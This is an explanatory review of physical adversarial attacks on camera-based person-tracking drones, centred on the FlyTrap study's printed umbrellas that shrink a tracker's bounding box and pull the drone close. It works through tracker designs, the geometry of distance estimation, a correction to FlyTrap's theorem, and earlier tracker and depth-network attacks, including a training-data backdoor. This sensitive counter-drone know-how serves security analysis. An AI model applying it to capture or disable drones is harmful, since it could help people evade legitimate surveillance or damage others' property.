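# Physical adversarial attacks on camera-based target-tracking drones and their distance estimation

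## How does a drone follow a person with one camera?

A target-tracking drone is a small aircraft that steers itself to follow a chosen person or object at a set distance. People buy these drones to film themselves cycling or hiking, and police forces, border guards and stalkers also use them. Most use a camera and a neural network that draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the person in each video image. The drone then moves to keep the box in the middle of the image and at the same size.

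Physical adversarial attacks on these drones shrink the box that the neural network draws around the person. Someone on the ground holds up a printed adversarial pattern, an image computed to make the network give a chosen wrong output. The flight software treats a smaller box as a person farther away, so the drone flies closer. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) calls this a distance-pulling attack. The group, at the University of California, Irvine, prepared the study for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium of February 2026 and tested printed umbrellas on four research trackers and three commercial drones. A drone that comes close enough is easier to catch in a net, disrupt through its sensors or hit. *FlyTrap* notes that the person under the umbrella may be a criminal escaping the police or the victim of a stalker.

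### One turn of the loop

The drone runs two control loops at once. In the inner loop, the flight controller keeps the aircraft level and stable and carries out navigation commands. The outer loop produces those commands by processing the images, tracking the target, estimating its distance and planning the path. If an attack causes tracking errors, the inner loop still works normally, so the drone stays stable but flies to the wrong place.

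The operator of the drone that Xie and colleagues built for their experiments opens a web page with the live video and draws a rectangle around a person. Drawing accurately is hard when the camera is in the air, so a second network, an object detector, finds the people in the image, and the software keeps the detected box that overlaps most with the hand-drawn one. This first image, with its corrected box, becomes the template frame, which shows the tracker its target. The tracker then looks for that target in every later image, called a search frame.

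For each search frame, the tracker outputs several candidate boxes. Each candidate has a horizontal and vertical centre position, a width, a height and a confidence score, which is the tracker's estimate of how likely the box is to be correct. The control program uses only the candidate with the highest score, and ignores it if that score is below a threshold. Otherwise, the program calculates how far the drone should move along each of three axes.

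The drone moves according to the position and size of the box in the picture. If the box drifts to one side, the drone turns or slides sideways, and if it drifts up or down, the drone changes height. The drone uses the size of the box to keep its distance. Suppose the box is 200 pixels tall at the start and shrinks to 160 as the person walks away. The controller moves the drone forward until the box is 200 pixels tall again. It doesn't have to calculate the distance in metres, because the size of the first box stands in for the distance to keep.

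The rule behind such movements can be very simple. *Learning Approach to Efficient Vision-based Active Tracking of a Flying Target* (2025), a simulation study of one drone chasing another, uses for comparison a basic controller that sets each speed to a constant times the matching error. According to the paper, this controller can follow the target only while the detector that supplies the box is accurate. *Real-Time Visual Intelligence on Low-Cost UAVs* (2026) describes a follow function for a real drone, the DJI Tello, which is cheap and has no depth sensor. The box surrounds the person's face. The position of its centre controls turning and sideways movement, and its area controls movement forward and back. The program smooths these commands with PID control, a standard method that weighs the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

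In both designs, the controller has no independent way to check the box. If the tracker draws the box too small, the controller receives the same input as when the person walks away, so it flies the drone forward.

### Finding the same person again

During the flight, a single-object tracker draws the box around the target. This neural network receives one picture of the target and then finds it in each later video frame. A detector, by contrast, looks for every member of a class such as "person" without singling one out. Because a tracker has to work on targets that were absent from its training data, it learns to compare two pictures.

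SiamRPN, the older of the two designs relevant here, does the comparison with a convolutional network. This kind of network slides small filters across an image and records where they respond. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers to larger shapes. The output is a grid of numbers called features. SiamRPN, described in *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2018), has two parts. The "Siamese" part extracts features from the template and the search image. The "region proposal" part has two branches, one that scores how well each candidate place matches the target and one that adjusts the box there. Because the template stays the same, the network computes the template's features only once, and the tracker ran at 160 frames a second.

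In *SiamRPN++*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) write the underlying comparison as f(z, x) = φ(z) ∗ φ(x) + b. Here z is the template, x is the search image, φ is the network that turns each into features, and b is a constant offset. The star stands for cross-correlation, in which the software lays the template's feature grid over every position of the search image's grid and records how well the two match. The result is a similarity map that should peak at the person. They also showed how to use much deeper feature networks in this design. Their version with ResNet-50, a deep general-purpose image network, ran at 35 frames a second, and a version with the lighter MobileNet ran at 70. The four research trackers that Xie and colleagues attacked were MixFormer and SiamRPN with three different feature networks (AlexNet, ResNet and MobileNet).

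A tracker of this kind crops the picture to a region around the last box and searches only there. *SRRT* (2022), a paper on how to choose that region, explains that a larger region is less likely to lose a fast-moving target but takes longer to process and lets in more distractors, such as other people in similar clothes. Many trackers fix the region at 16 or 25 times the area of the last box.

The search region therefore changes with the box. MMTracking's open implementation of SiamRPN, *Source code for mmtrack.models.sot.siamrpn*, centres the region on the box and calculates its size from the box's width and height. If the region has 16 times the box's area, a box 100 pixels square gives a region 400 pixels square, and if the next box is only 50 pixels square, the region after that is 200 pixels square. The software then zooms in by enlarging the smaller region to the network's usual input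 size. This works well when the person really has walked away, but if the small box was a mistake, the region may now exclude the parts of the person that would have let the tracker correct it. According to Xie and colleagues, a passer-by failed to draw the tracker off their umbrella because he was outside the search region while he was some way off.

### The brake on sudden changes

SiamRPN has a further safeguard. After the network has scored the candidate boxes, the tracker lowers the score of any whose size is very different from that of the box in the previous frame, because such a candidate is probably an error. *SiamCAR* (2019), which describes a related tracker, explains that a box's size and shape normally change very little from one video frame to the next.

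*Robust Instance Tracking via Uncertainty Flow* (2020) gives a formula for this penalty. The tracker multiplies each candidate's matching score by exp(k · (1 − R · S)), where the constant k sets how harsh the penalty is. R is the factor by which the candidate's ratio of width to height differs from that of the previous box, and S is the factor by which its size differs. Both are at least 1, whether the box grows or shrinks. An unchanged box has R = S = 1 and keeps its score. A box of half or double the size with the same proportions has S = 2, so its score is multiplied by exp(−k). A second penalty lowers the scores of candidates whose centre is far from the previous box's centre.

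The tracker may also smooth the winning box. In *Ocean*, another tracker of this type, the reported size is weighted 70 per cent to the new measurement and 30 per cent to the previous reported size. If the network's measurement drops from 100 pixels to 50 and stays there, the tracker reports 65, then 54.5, then about 51. Smoothing this weak delays a wrong size by a few frames but does not prevent it.

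How well the penalty protects against a slow change depends on which earlier box size it uses for comparison. Xie and colleagues say that SiamRPN penalises boxes that differ greatly from the initial size. The formula above and the one in *Ocean* compare with the previous frame instead, which penalises gradual change much less. With k = 0.2, chosen here only as an example, halving the box in one step lowers the score by 18 per cent. Shrinking it by about 5 per cent a frame lowers each frame's score by 1 per cent, and the box reaches half size after some fourteen frames. A tracker has to allow gradual shrinking, or it would lose anyone who walked away from the camera.

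Some researchers doubt that the penalty belongs in these trackers. *IG-TRACK* (2020) traces it to SiamFC, an earlier tracker that could find only the target's position and had to estimate its size by other means. SiamRPN has a branch that predicts width and height directly, so *IG-TRACK* argues that it no longer needs the penalty.

### MixFormer

*MixFormer* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) dispenses with such corrections. Its tracker is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. It cuts the template and the search region into small overlapping patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. An operation called attention then updates each token with information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that match it best. SiamRPN computes the features of its two pictures separately and compares them afterwards. MixFormer updates the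 search tokens with information from both the search region and the template from the first stage onwards, so the features of the search region already depend on the target. Template tokens are updated only with information from other template tokens, which saves computation and keeps distractors in the search region from affecting the template.

One version of MixFormer estimates how likely each point in the search region is to be the top left corner of the box, and does the same for the bottom right corner. It then places each corner at the average of these positions, weighted by probability. The box needs no size penalty or other post-processing. It still depends on the previous frame, because MixFormer also cuts out the search region around the target's last known position.

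A separate small module computes the confidence score by comparing what the tracker has found with the first image of the target. Because people turn round and light changes, MixFormer keeps some newer templates as well as the original. At intervals it replaces the newer ones with the highest-scoring recent view, provided that view scores at least 0.5. MixFormer is slower as a result, running at 25 frames a second on a desktop graphics card compared with 160 for the original SiamRPN, though the two groups used different machines.

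The tracker uses the confidence score to pick the winning box, and the score can determine whether the controller acts on that box. MixFormer also uses it to select new templates. The score measures resemblance to the target, not whether the box is the right size, so a small box around something that resembles the target can score well.

### What the makers disclose

Users of commercial drones see much the same cycle. In DJI's *Mavic Pro User Manual* (2016), the pilot taps the subject or drags a box around it. The box turns green while the drone is tracking and red if the drone could not identify the object. In DroneXL's *DJI Active Track 360 Full Tutorial* (2024), the pilot still drags a box over the subject, and the drone then locks on.

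How the drone then moves depends on the mode. In DJI's definitions for app developers, the aircraft follows behind the subject at a constant distance in Trace and flies alongside in Profile. In Spotlight, the camera follows the subject but the aircraft does not hold its distance. The trade site DroneDJ describes nearly the same set for newer models, with "Parallel" in place of Profile. A false box size can draw the drone closer only where the software controls the distance, so Spotlight should be largely immune. Even in the automatic modes, the pilot may still use roll and throttle, according to DJI's software documentation, while the mission controls pitch (the forward and backward tilt that moves the aircraft towards or away from the subject), yaw and the camera mount.

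Drones usually follow people at short distances. Droneblog quotes DJI's support staff as recommending 4 to 20 metres between a DJI Air 3 and the person it tracks. Xie and colleagues also give about 20 metres as the usual limit for following people with the Skydio 2 and DJI's Mini series. Two of the drones they tested, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 (whose follow mode is called Dolly Track), stay only about 2 metres from their user by default. By contrast, Xie and colleagues mention a Skydio police drone with a 65-fold zoom that can track a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away.

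Some follow modes use a position signal as well as the picture, or in place of it. *What's DJI Active Track and when do you use it?*, an article by Manon for the retailer Coolblue, says that DJI's older Follow Me function tracked the GPS position of the remote control and so could follow only the pilot, while its successor, ActiveTrack, combines GPS with image recognition. A retailer's article is weak evidence for how flight software works. If a drone did know its target's position from a phone or a beacon, it could check the box against that position. This could help only a user who carries the device, which a stranger under surveillance does not.

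In its mode definitions, DJI promises a "constant distance" but doesn't explain how the drone measures it. The definitions also don't specify the tracking network, the confidence threshold, or whether following uses the stereo cameras or range sensors that many drones carry to avoid collisions. Xie and colleagues call control by box size the most widely adopted strategy in real-world systems, but the three works they cite for this are academic projects from 2014 to 2018. That current commercial drones use it is a plausible inference, which could be tested by watching how a drone moves when the box around its target shrinks.

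### The vocabulary of attacks

Makers keep their trackers secret, so how much an attacker knows about them is a central question, and research on adversarial patterns has standard terms for it. For example, a supermarket till might use a camera and a neural network to recognise fruit, and someone might design a sticker to make it register apples as bananas. A shopper would see only a blotch of colour on an apple, but the network would give a high score for "banana". The sticker is an adversarial pattern. It is a physical one because it has to work as a printed object under changing light and from changing angles. A digital attack avoids those difficulties by altering the pixels of an image file directly.

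In a white-box attack, the designer has a full copy of the network, so he can calculate how changing any dot of the sticker would raise or lower the banana score and improve the design accordingly. In a black-box attack, he can only put fruit on the till and read the display. He may then design the sticker against another fruit-recognising network that he has a copy of, and hope that it also works on the till. A pattern's transferability is how well it works on a model other than the one it was computed against. Some transfer is common, because networks trained for similar tasks often depend on similar features, but it isn't guaranteed for any given pair of models.

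SiamRPN and MixFormer are public, so attacks on them can be white-box. The trackers in the DJI and HoverAir drones were black boxes to Xie and colleagues, who had to use patterns computed against the public trackers. They argue that a determined attacker could make a white-box attack possible by buying the same model of drone and reverse-engineering its tracker, but they did not do this for any of the three products they tested.

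## Why can a single camera be misled about distance?

A camera records the direction from which light arrives but not how far it has travelled. An object therefore looks the same size as another that is twice as large and twice as far away. A drone that uses the size of the bounding box to keep its distance relies on the box always surrounding the same thing. If the box shifts to something smaller, such as a figure on an umbrella, the drone moves closer until the box returns to its usual size, and the ratio of the two objects' sizes determines where it stops.

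### Size and distance in one image

The pinhole model, the simplest description of a camera, treats the lens as a tiny hole through which light travels in straight lines. In this model, an object of length s at distance d from the camera has a length in the image of p = f s / d pixels, where f is the focal length, also in pixels, and describes how strongly the lens magnifies. With an illustrative focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m person at 12 m, an 85 cm toddler at 6 m and a 17 cm doll at 1.2 m all appear about 142 pixels tall.

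Rearranged, the relation is d = f s / p. The drone can measure p, and its maker knows f, but the image does not contain s, the object's real size. Xie and colleagues know s for the object in their recorded videos, so they can use this equation to calculate the drone's distance before they simulate its approach.

The same problem affects whole scenes. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey of methods for judging distance from one picture, calls the task ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. Scenes of different scale can produce identical images, so a photograph of a model village can be mistaken for one of a real village.

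The lens adds another ambiguity. *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) uses the pinhole model to show that the image stays the same if the focal length and every distance grow by the same factor. A drone's software can remove this ambiguity by using the known focal length of its lens, but the size of the object remains unknown.

### Where the drone stops

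A controller that holds the size of the box does not need to know s, provided that s never changes. At the start, the box around a person of height s_person at the set distance d0 is f s_person / d0 pixels tall, and the controller tries to keep it that tall. Suppose that the box later surrounds something of true height s_box. At a distance d, this box is f s_box / d pixels tall. The drone stops moving when the two heights are equal, which gives

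d = d0 × (s_box / s_person).

The focal length cancels out, so the result is the same for any camera that doesn't zoom during the flight. The drone's new distance is its old distance multiplied by the ratio of the two sizes.

A single camera can misjudge distance without any attack. If a person 1.7 m tall crouches to a height of 1 m and the tracker's bounding box shrinks to match, a drone set to follow at 12 m should move in to about 7 m.

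Now suppose the same person opens an umbrella and the box locks on to a printed figure 0.5 m tall. The drone settles at 12 × 0.5 / 1.7, or about 3.5 m. It comes no closer because the figure would then be more than 142 pixels tall and the controller would treat the person as too close. A figure of fixed size therefore stops the drone at a fixed distance. The drone would come to 0.5 m, where someone could hit it with the umbrella, only if the box surrounded a region about 7 cm tall.

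The region inside the tracker's box has to change during the approach, because a printed figure of fixed size would not work. A 7 cm figure is small enough to bring the drone within reach, but at 12 m it would be 6 pixels tall in the example camera, which is probably too small for a tracker to recognise. A figure large enough to attract the box at 12 m would stop the drone several metres away.

The drone moves forward as long as s_box / d is smaller than s_person / d0. In this example, the enclosed region must measure less than about 14 cm for every metre of remaining distance: under 85 cm at 6 m, 28 cm at 2 m and 7 cm at 0.5 m. Once the drone has stopped, it will go further only if the region shrinks by a larger proportion than the distance does.

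Experiments by Xie and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared ordinary patterns with ones made by progressive distance-pulling, their method for computing a pattern that keeps the box shrinking as the drone approaches. With the ordinary patterns, the box stayed on one area of the umbrella, such as a human-shaped patch, and covered nearly the same proportion of the umbrella at every distance. In tests that started 6 to 12 m away, the progressive patterns brought the drone to 0.5 m every time, while none of the ordinary ones did.

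The starting distance matters as much as the size of the figure. The DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 normally stay 2 m from the user, so an attack has to reduce that distance by only three-quarters to bring them within 0.5 m. For a person 1.7 m tall, a fixed region about 43 cm tall is enough. The smallest consumer drones are therefore easier to pull into a collision than one that starts at 12 m, even with a pattern that never shrinks the bounding box any further.

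The formula leaves out the viewing angle. A drone views the person from above, which makes them appear shorter than at eye level, while the umbrella can face the camera squarely. From 30 degrees above the horizontal, a standing person's apparent height falls to about 87 per cent. The 0.5 m figure then stops the drone at about 4.1 m instead of 3.5 m. Distance here means the straight line from the camera to the target, so a drone flying 5 m above the umbrella must also descend to get that close. The control loop can make it descend, because the drone loses height when the person drifts down in the picture as it approaches.

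### A theorem that mixes lengths and areas

Xie and colleagues turn this geometry into a theorem, which they use to set how small the box must be at each stage of the approach. Its main quantity is the shrink rate r, which they define as the area of the attacked bounding box divided by the visible area of the umbrella. It also uses λ = s_u / s_h, the size of the umbrella divided by the size of the person. According to the theorem, the drone moves from its starting distance d0 to a chosen final distance d_a when r = d_a / (λ d0).

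The proof begins with the umbrella's length in the image, f s_u / d. The attack multiplies this length by r, and the drone advances until the result equals the person's original length in the image:

f s_u r / d = f s_h / d0, and so d = λ r d0.

This is the stopping formula from above, since r s_u is the length of the region inside the box. The algebra is correct if r is a ratio of lengths, but the paper defines r as a ratio of areas. It also calls λ an "area ratio" although it builds λ from lengths. Halving both sides of a rectangle quarters its area, so the two kinds of ratio give very different distances. If r is a ratio of areas and the box keeps its proportions, the length is multiplied by √r, and the theorem should read d = λ √r d0.

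The difference affects the claim by Xie and colleagues that a shrink rate of 0.5 already halves the tracking distance. If the rate is a ratio of areas and the umbrella is the same size as the person (λ = 1), a rate of 0.5 leaves about 71 per cent of the distance. To halve the distance, the area must fall to a quarter. The table gives the results for a drone that starts at 12 m.

| Area of box ÷ area of umbrella | Ratio of lengths | Stopping distance | Distance if the area ratio goes straight into the theorem |
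|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 8.5 m | 6.0 m |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 6.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.8 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.2 m | 0.12 m |

The group's drone uses the area of the box to adjust its distance, but this doesn't make the theorem correct. An object's area in the image falls with the square of its distance, so a controller that holds the area constant has to take the same square root.

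An umbrella and a person also have different shapes, so λ depends on what the controller measures. Suppose the umbrella is 1 m across and fills a square box, while the person's box is 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide. An attack that halves the area shrinks the umbrella's box to a square about 71 cm on each side. A controller that keeps the box's height constant then brings the drone from 12 m to about 5 m, while one that keeps the area constant stops it at about 9.2 m. So even with the theorem corrected, a shrink rate alone doesn't give a distance in metres.

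The two published versions also have a smaller inconsistency. For each stage of the simulated approach, the theorem should supply an upper limit on the shrink rate. In the symposium's proceedings, Xie and colleagues say they get this limit by multiplying the ratio of distances by λ. In the extended version they divide by λ, as the theorem requires. Either limit is too high if the software applies it to areas. In that case, with λ = 1, a pattern that only just met the limit for 6 m would stop the drone at 8.5 m.

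The error probably did little harm to the physical experiments. For the umbrellas they printed to study the approach, the researchers aimed for the smallest possible box rather than the theorem's limit. They also recorded the drone's final distances, which do not depend on the theorem. The error matters to anyone who uses a shrink rate measured on recorded video to predict distance.

### Assuming a height, a floor or a movement

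A drone could estimate the distance in metres instead of keeping the target's bounding box at a constant size. With one camera, the estimate needs some other assumption in place of the target's unknown real size.

The simplest assumption is that every person has the same height, say 1.7 m. The software puts this value into d = f s / p to calculate the distance. A child 1.2 m tall standing 10 m away then appears to be about 14 m away. This method offers no protection against a shrunken box. When the box surrounds a 0.5 m figure at 12 m, the software calculates a distance of about 41 m and flies the drone forward. The calculated distance falls to the desired 12 m when the true distance is 3.5 m, which is also where the simpler controller stops.

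Another method estimates distance from the position of the person's feet in the image. The software uses this position and the camera's tilt to calculate θ, the angle of the feet below the horizon. If the drone is at a known height h above flat ground, the horizontal distance is h / tan θ. For a drone 5 m up, the feet of a person 12 m away are about 23 degrees below the horizon. The software treats the bottom edge of the bounding box as the position of the feet.

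An attack on the box can move this edge too, but with less effect. If the box jumps to a figure whose lower edge is 1 m above the ground, the line of sight through that edge meets the ground 15 m from the drone instead of 12 m. A drone trying to hold 12 m would then move in to 9.6 m. Lowering the top of the box would not bring the drone any closer, because the calculation ignores the top. The attack also cannot raise the bottom edge higher than the umbrella. The error is larger when the drone flies lower, and at a height of 2 m the same figure would bring it to 6 m. Even without an attack, the method fails on slopes and steps, when the drone misjudges its height, and when a wall or tall grass hides the person's feet.

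A drone can also estimate distance by sliding sideways, because near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones. If it slides b metres and a stationary object shifts by x pixels, the object's distance is f b / x. With the example camera, a slide of half a metre shifts a person at 12 m by about 42 pixels. This method doesn't require an assumed size, but it does require that the drone knows how far it moved and that the person stood still, and people who are being followed are usually walking. If the person walks 25 cm in the same direction during the slide, the shift halves and the calculated distance doubles to 24 m.

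*Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* combines this kind of geometry with a neural network for robots. It compares the network to a pair of cameras that must re-estimate the distance between its lenses for every image. If that estimate is wrong, the network can still get relative distances right, but the whole scene comes out too large or too small.

### Networks that learn distance from pictures

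The most general single-camera method is a neural network that produces a depth map, an image that gives an estimated distance for every pixel. The network learns from many pictures with known distances which features go with which distances. These features can include familiar objects, surface texture and perspective. According to *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), van Dijk and de Croon altered pictures to find out which clues one such network used. The network relied mainly on how high objects stood in the image and less on how large they looked, so it had learned something like the ground method above.

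These networks come in two kinds. A relative-depth network gives the order and proportions of the distances in a scene but not their scale. If D is a valid output, so is αD + β for any positive scale α and, in many designs, any shift β. A metric-depth network gives distances in metres. *CeRLP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, explains that many general-purpose networks give relative depth because their training images come from collections with conflicting scales, so the training deliberately removes scale. Before a robot can navigate by the output, it has to find the scale and shift that convert it into real distances. If a drone found them from the person's assumed height, its distance estimate would still depend on that assumption.

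Metric networks do this conversion themselves, and recent ones also correct for the camera, either by converting each picture to a standard focal length or by estimating the focal length. But *DfD-GS* (2026) points out that absolute distance remains ambiguous after such corrections, so the network infers it largely from patterns in its training data. The paper adds a physical clue, the blur of out-of-focus objects, which depends on distance in a known way. This clue helps only if the lens blurs visibly over the distances in question, and small drone cameras generally keep most of a scene sharp.

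Jiang and colleagues measured how often the learned scale is wrong. They ran 11 recent metric networks on 4,406 pictures of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes, testing seven of the networks both with and without the true focal length. They counted a picture as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had an estimated distance within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The lowest failure rate was 7.7 per cent, from MoGe-3 when given the true focal length. Without the focal length, MoGe-3 failed on 23.8 per cent of the pictures.

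In 78.8 per cent of these failures, the network got the shape of the scene right and only its overall scale wrong. When the researchers multiplied each depth map by the best single correction factor, 98.3 per cent of the failures disappeared, but they calculated that factor from the true distances, which a drone would not have. They illustrate the problem with a photograph of a blank wall, which could be 1 m or 5 m away.

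The objects in a picture affected the scale that the networks estimated. In one of the test collections, a robot arm filmed scenes twice along the same path, once with objects on a table and once with the table empty. On 371 matched pairs, the networks failed on average on 49 per cent of the empty-table pictures and 30 per cent of those with objects. Adding the objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 networks. The improvement was almost the same when the researchers looked only at the background, so the objects had changed the estimated scale of the whole scene. An open field has few objects to compare with a person, and an umbrella that hides the person removes the most useful object for judging scale.

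Another result is more relevant to printed umbrellas. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on recordings of boards and floors covered with ordinary posters and other printed material, at typical distances of 1 to 2 m. In all 44 combinations of network and recording, the network underestimated the distance on average, typically by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3, although nobody had designed the posters to mislead it. The same networks did well on an office scene filmed with the same camera, so the camera did not cause the errors. However, the recordings with and without posters were separate and the camera followed different paths, so the experiment shows only a correlation between posters and errors.

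To pull a drone in, an attacker has to make it overestimate its distance to the person it is following, since an underestimate would make it back away. On the empty-table pictures, nearly all the failures that most networks shared were overestimates. In ten pictures on which every network failed, one of the stronger networks, MoGe-2, overestimated distances by factors of 1.6 to 4. The scenes themselves caused these errors, though, and nobody has shown that a person could cause them with an umbrella. The researchers also left out aerial pictures, because those available to them were taken from heights of about 80 m and above, so the failure rates may not hold for a drone that follows someone from 10 m away.

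### Physical attacks on learned distance

*DepthVanish* (2025), which attacks a two-camera system, says that most security research on depth estimation has concerned single-camera networks, because they depend so heavily on what they have learned about typical scenes. Researchers tried printed patches against these networks in 2022. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) cites later work, including a three-dimensional attack on driving systems and another that uses road markings, both from 2024. *Scratched Lenses* concerns interference with the camera's optics, which someone on the ground could hardly cause in a stranger's drone in flight.

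Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected coloured light onto an object to try to make it vanish from the depth map. They wanted the network to give the object the distance of the wall behind it. They tested candidate patterns on the real object with a real camera and kept those that worked best. The attack was black-box because it needed only the network's depth maps.

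The projected light made most of a sofa and half of a gas stove vanish from an older network's depth estimates. The team then tested the small version of Depth Anything V2, a widely used modern network. Without the projected light, the network correctly placed a locker in front of a neighbouring shelf. With the light, nearly everything except the locker's edges appeared to be as far away as the wall. The locker scored 0.31 on a scale from 0, meaning that the object's depth has vanished, to 1, meaning that it is fully present.

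An error in this direction would draw a drone closer, since a near object seemed far away. But the scene was an indoor model at one-twelfth of real size, and the researchers tailored the light to one object in one setting. A drone in flight would view the object from changing distances and angles. Kusakabe and colleagues also acknowledge that the light is strong and easy to notice. Their results give reason for caution about purely digital tests, because a pattern that made half of the locker vanish in simulation had a much weaker effect when they projected it onto the real object.

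An attacker with access to the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) altered the recorded distance of a target object in some of the training pictures and filled in the surroundings so that the false depth maps looked consistent. They report that the backdoor worked on several networks, in digital tests and in the physical world. Someone who only holds up an umbrella has no such access. The threat is more relevant to a drone maker that trains its network on data from outside sources.

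These attacks show that learned distance estimates can be falsified, but none involved a drone following a person, so they do not show that an attacker could steer a drone this way. If a drone used a depth network to estimate the distance at the centre of the box, shrinking the box would no longer be enough, because the smaller box would still contain part of the umbrella at its true distance. The attacker would also have to make that part look farther away. However, the tracker and the depth network would receive the same image, so a single printed surface could in principle be designed to mislead both.

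## What had earlier attacks on visual trackers shown?

Before Xie and colleagues used umbrellas to attack trackers, researchers had mainly tried to make trackers lose a target or follow the wrong one. Several of their methods also shrank the bounding box, and in 2019 one team tested patterns against a real drone that used the size of the box to keep its distance. None of these researchers were trying to pull a drone closer.

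### Loss, switching and misjudged distance

Suppose a police drone is following a suspect across a car park. In a target-loss attack, the tracker loses the suspect or its bounding box drifts onto a hedge, and the drone stops following him. In a target-switching attack, the box moves to a passer-by and the drone follows her instead. In a distance-estimation attack, the box stays on the suspect but is the wrong size, so the drone keeps following him but comes too close.

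If the tracker loses the suspect or switches to someone else, the operator can draw a new box around the suspect or fly the drone by hand. A switch may take longer to notice, because the tracker can give the wrong person a high confidence score. Xie and colleagues argue that such attacks only interrupt the tracking, whereas an attacker who pulls a drone within reach can capture it permanently.

This comparison is a little unfair because it weighs an interruption against a completed capture. An operator watching the video can also take over while the drone is approaching, so a distance-pulling attack succeeds only if the drone arrives before the operator reacts. A short interruption may be all a fugitive needs to reach a crowd or a doorway.

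### Changing the pixels of recorded video

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*, trained a neural network to make the tracker SiamRPN++ lose its target by adding faint noise to video frames before they reached the tracker. The noise lowered the matching scores where the target was ("cooling") and made the predicted box smaller ("shrinking"). A box that is too small also shrinks the next search region, so errors build up and make the tracker more likely to lose the target.

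On LaSOT, a large collection of test videos, the noise cut the tracker's success score from 0.496 to 0.180. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. When the researchers altered only the template frame, the score never fell below 0.393. On another collection, OTB100, the computed noise cut the score from 0.696 to 0.349. Random noise could cut it to 0.389, but only when it was far more visible, so the main advantage of the computed noise was that it was harder to see.

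In one example, the boxes shrank while the target grew in the picture. A drone that received those boxes would have flown towards a target that was already getting closer, which is the error that a distance-pulling attack needs. However, the test was open-loop. The video was prerecorded, so a false box could not change the next picture, and the experiment could not show how a drone would respond.

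The noise was also much less effective against other trackers. It lowered the success score of DaSiamRPN from 0.458 to 0.400 and that of DiMP from 0.559 to 0.492. These drops of about 0.06 and 0.07 are small compared with the 0.316 drop for SiamRPN++ on the same videos, although Yan and colleagues call this transferability impressive.

Two years later, *Ad2Attack* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to drone footage. A tracker normally resizes each search region before analysing it. The attack replaced this step with a network that reduced the picture and then enlarged it again, adding misleading details. The aim was again to make the tracker lose the target, and the researchers trained the network both to shrink the tracker's box and to push it off centre.

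Fu and colleagues tested seven trackers on three collections of drone videos. SiamCAR's average success score fell the most, from 0.605 to 0.123. SiamRPN++ had the smallest proportional loss, from 0.583 to 0.354, even though the attack had been computed against it. The attack therefore transferred well to other trackers, whereas transfer was weak in the 2020 study. Results on one set of trackers are a poor guide to how well a pattern will work on others, such as the unpublished tracker in a commercial drone.

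*Ad2Attack* also includes what it calls a real-world test, in which the attack ran at 72 frames a second on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer suitable for drones. The attack still altered the picture inside the software, so an attacker would need control of the drone's computer and, with that control, would have little need to mislead the tracker.

In *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks on Siamese Visual Tracking*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker who could edit the images could control the box more precisely, choosing its size as well as its position. They laid a translucent pattern over the template frame and pasted a small patch, which they call a fake target, into the search frames. The tracker then reported the patch's position and size instead of the real target's. The same patterns worked on different videos and with other trackers.

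### Newer drone trackers

Transformer trackers such as MixFormer need a lot of computing power for a small drone. Adaptive trackers reduce the load by skipping some of the network's layers, or blocks, when a picture seems easy. For each block that it may skip, the tracker calculates a score g(x) from the current features x. If the score is above a threshold τ, the tracker runs the block and the output is f_run(x). Otherwise, it skips the block and the output is f_skip(x).

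Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* that the output jumps at the threshold τ. A tiny change in the input x can push the score across τ, which changes the output by the full difference between f_run(x) and f_skip(x). The ratio of output change to input change therefore has no upper limit. The researchers trained a network to add noise that reverses the decision to run or skip, changing each pixel by at most 2.5 per cent of its full range.

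The argument covers only pictures whose score is already near the threshold, so an experiment was needed to measure how often faint noise could reverse a decision. In the tracker AVTrack, the noise reversed fewer than 13 per cent of the decisions in the early blocks but 89 per cent from the sixth block onwards, where its effects had accumulated. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the box is close to the centre of the target. On DTB70, a collection of drone videos, the attack reduced AVTrack's precision from 84.3 to 16.1 per cent, while random noise reduced it only to 82.3 per cent. Another tracker, LGTrack, can skip only three blocks, and its precision fell less, from 84.0 to 47.7 per cent.

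Liang and colleagues also retrained older attacks for AVTrack and tested them on the same videos. The 2020 cooling-shrinking method left precision at 71.2 per cent and *Ad2Attack* left it at 71.9, so neither did much damage to the newer design. But another older method, RTAA, reduced it to 19.0 per cent without targeting the skipping decisions. These trackers therefore have at least one serious weakness besides block skipping. The new attack's clearer advantage over RTAA is speed, since the tracker ran at 62.5 frames a second under the new attack, compared with 4.6 under RTAA.

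Like the earlier digital studies, this study concerns recorded images and target loss. It shows that in 2026 someone who can alter a drone tracker's input can still disrupt it easily, but it provides no evidence on whether a printed object could do the same.

### Patterns in front of a real camera

Physical attacks began before any of these digital studies. Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, designed posters to draw a tracker's box away from a person walking past. They attacked GOTURN, an older tracker that takes a new template from every frame instead of keeping the first one. Once its box slips onto a poster, the poster becomes part of the next template.

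The researchers computed the patterns in simulated scenes, with full knowledge of the tracker, and compared several attack goals. Patterns that shrank the tracker's bounding box were the strongest and took the least computing. Patterns that enlarged the box worked poorly in later tests with a real camera, because the larger search area still contained the person, so the tracker recovered.

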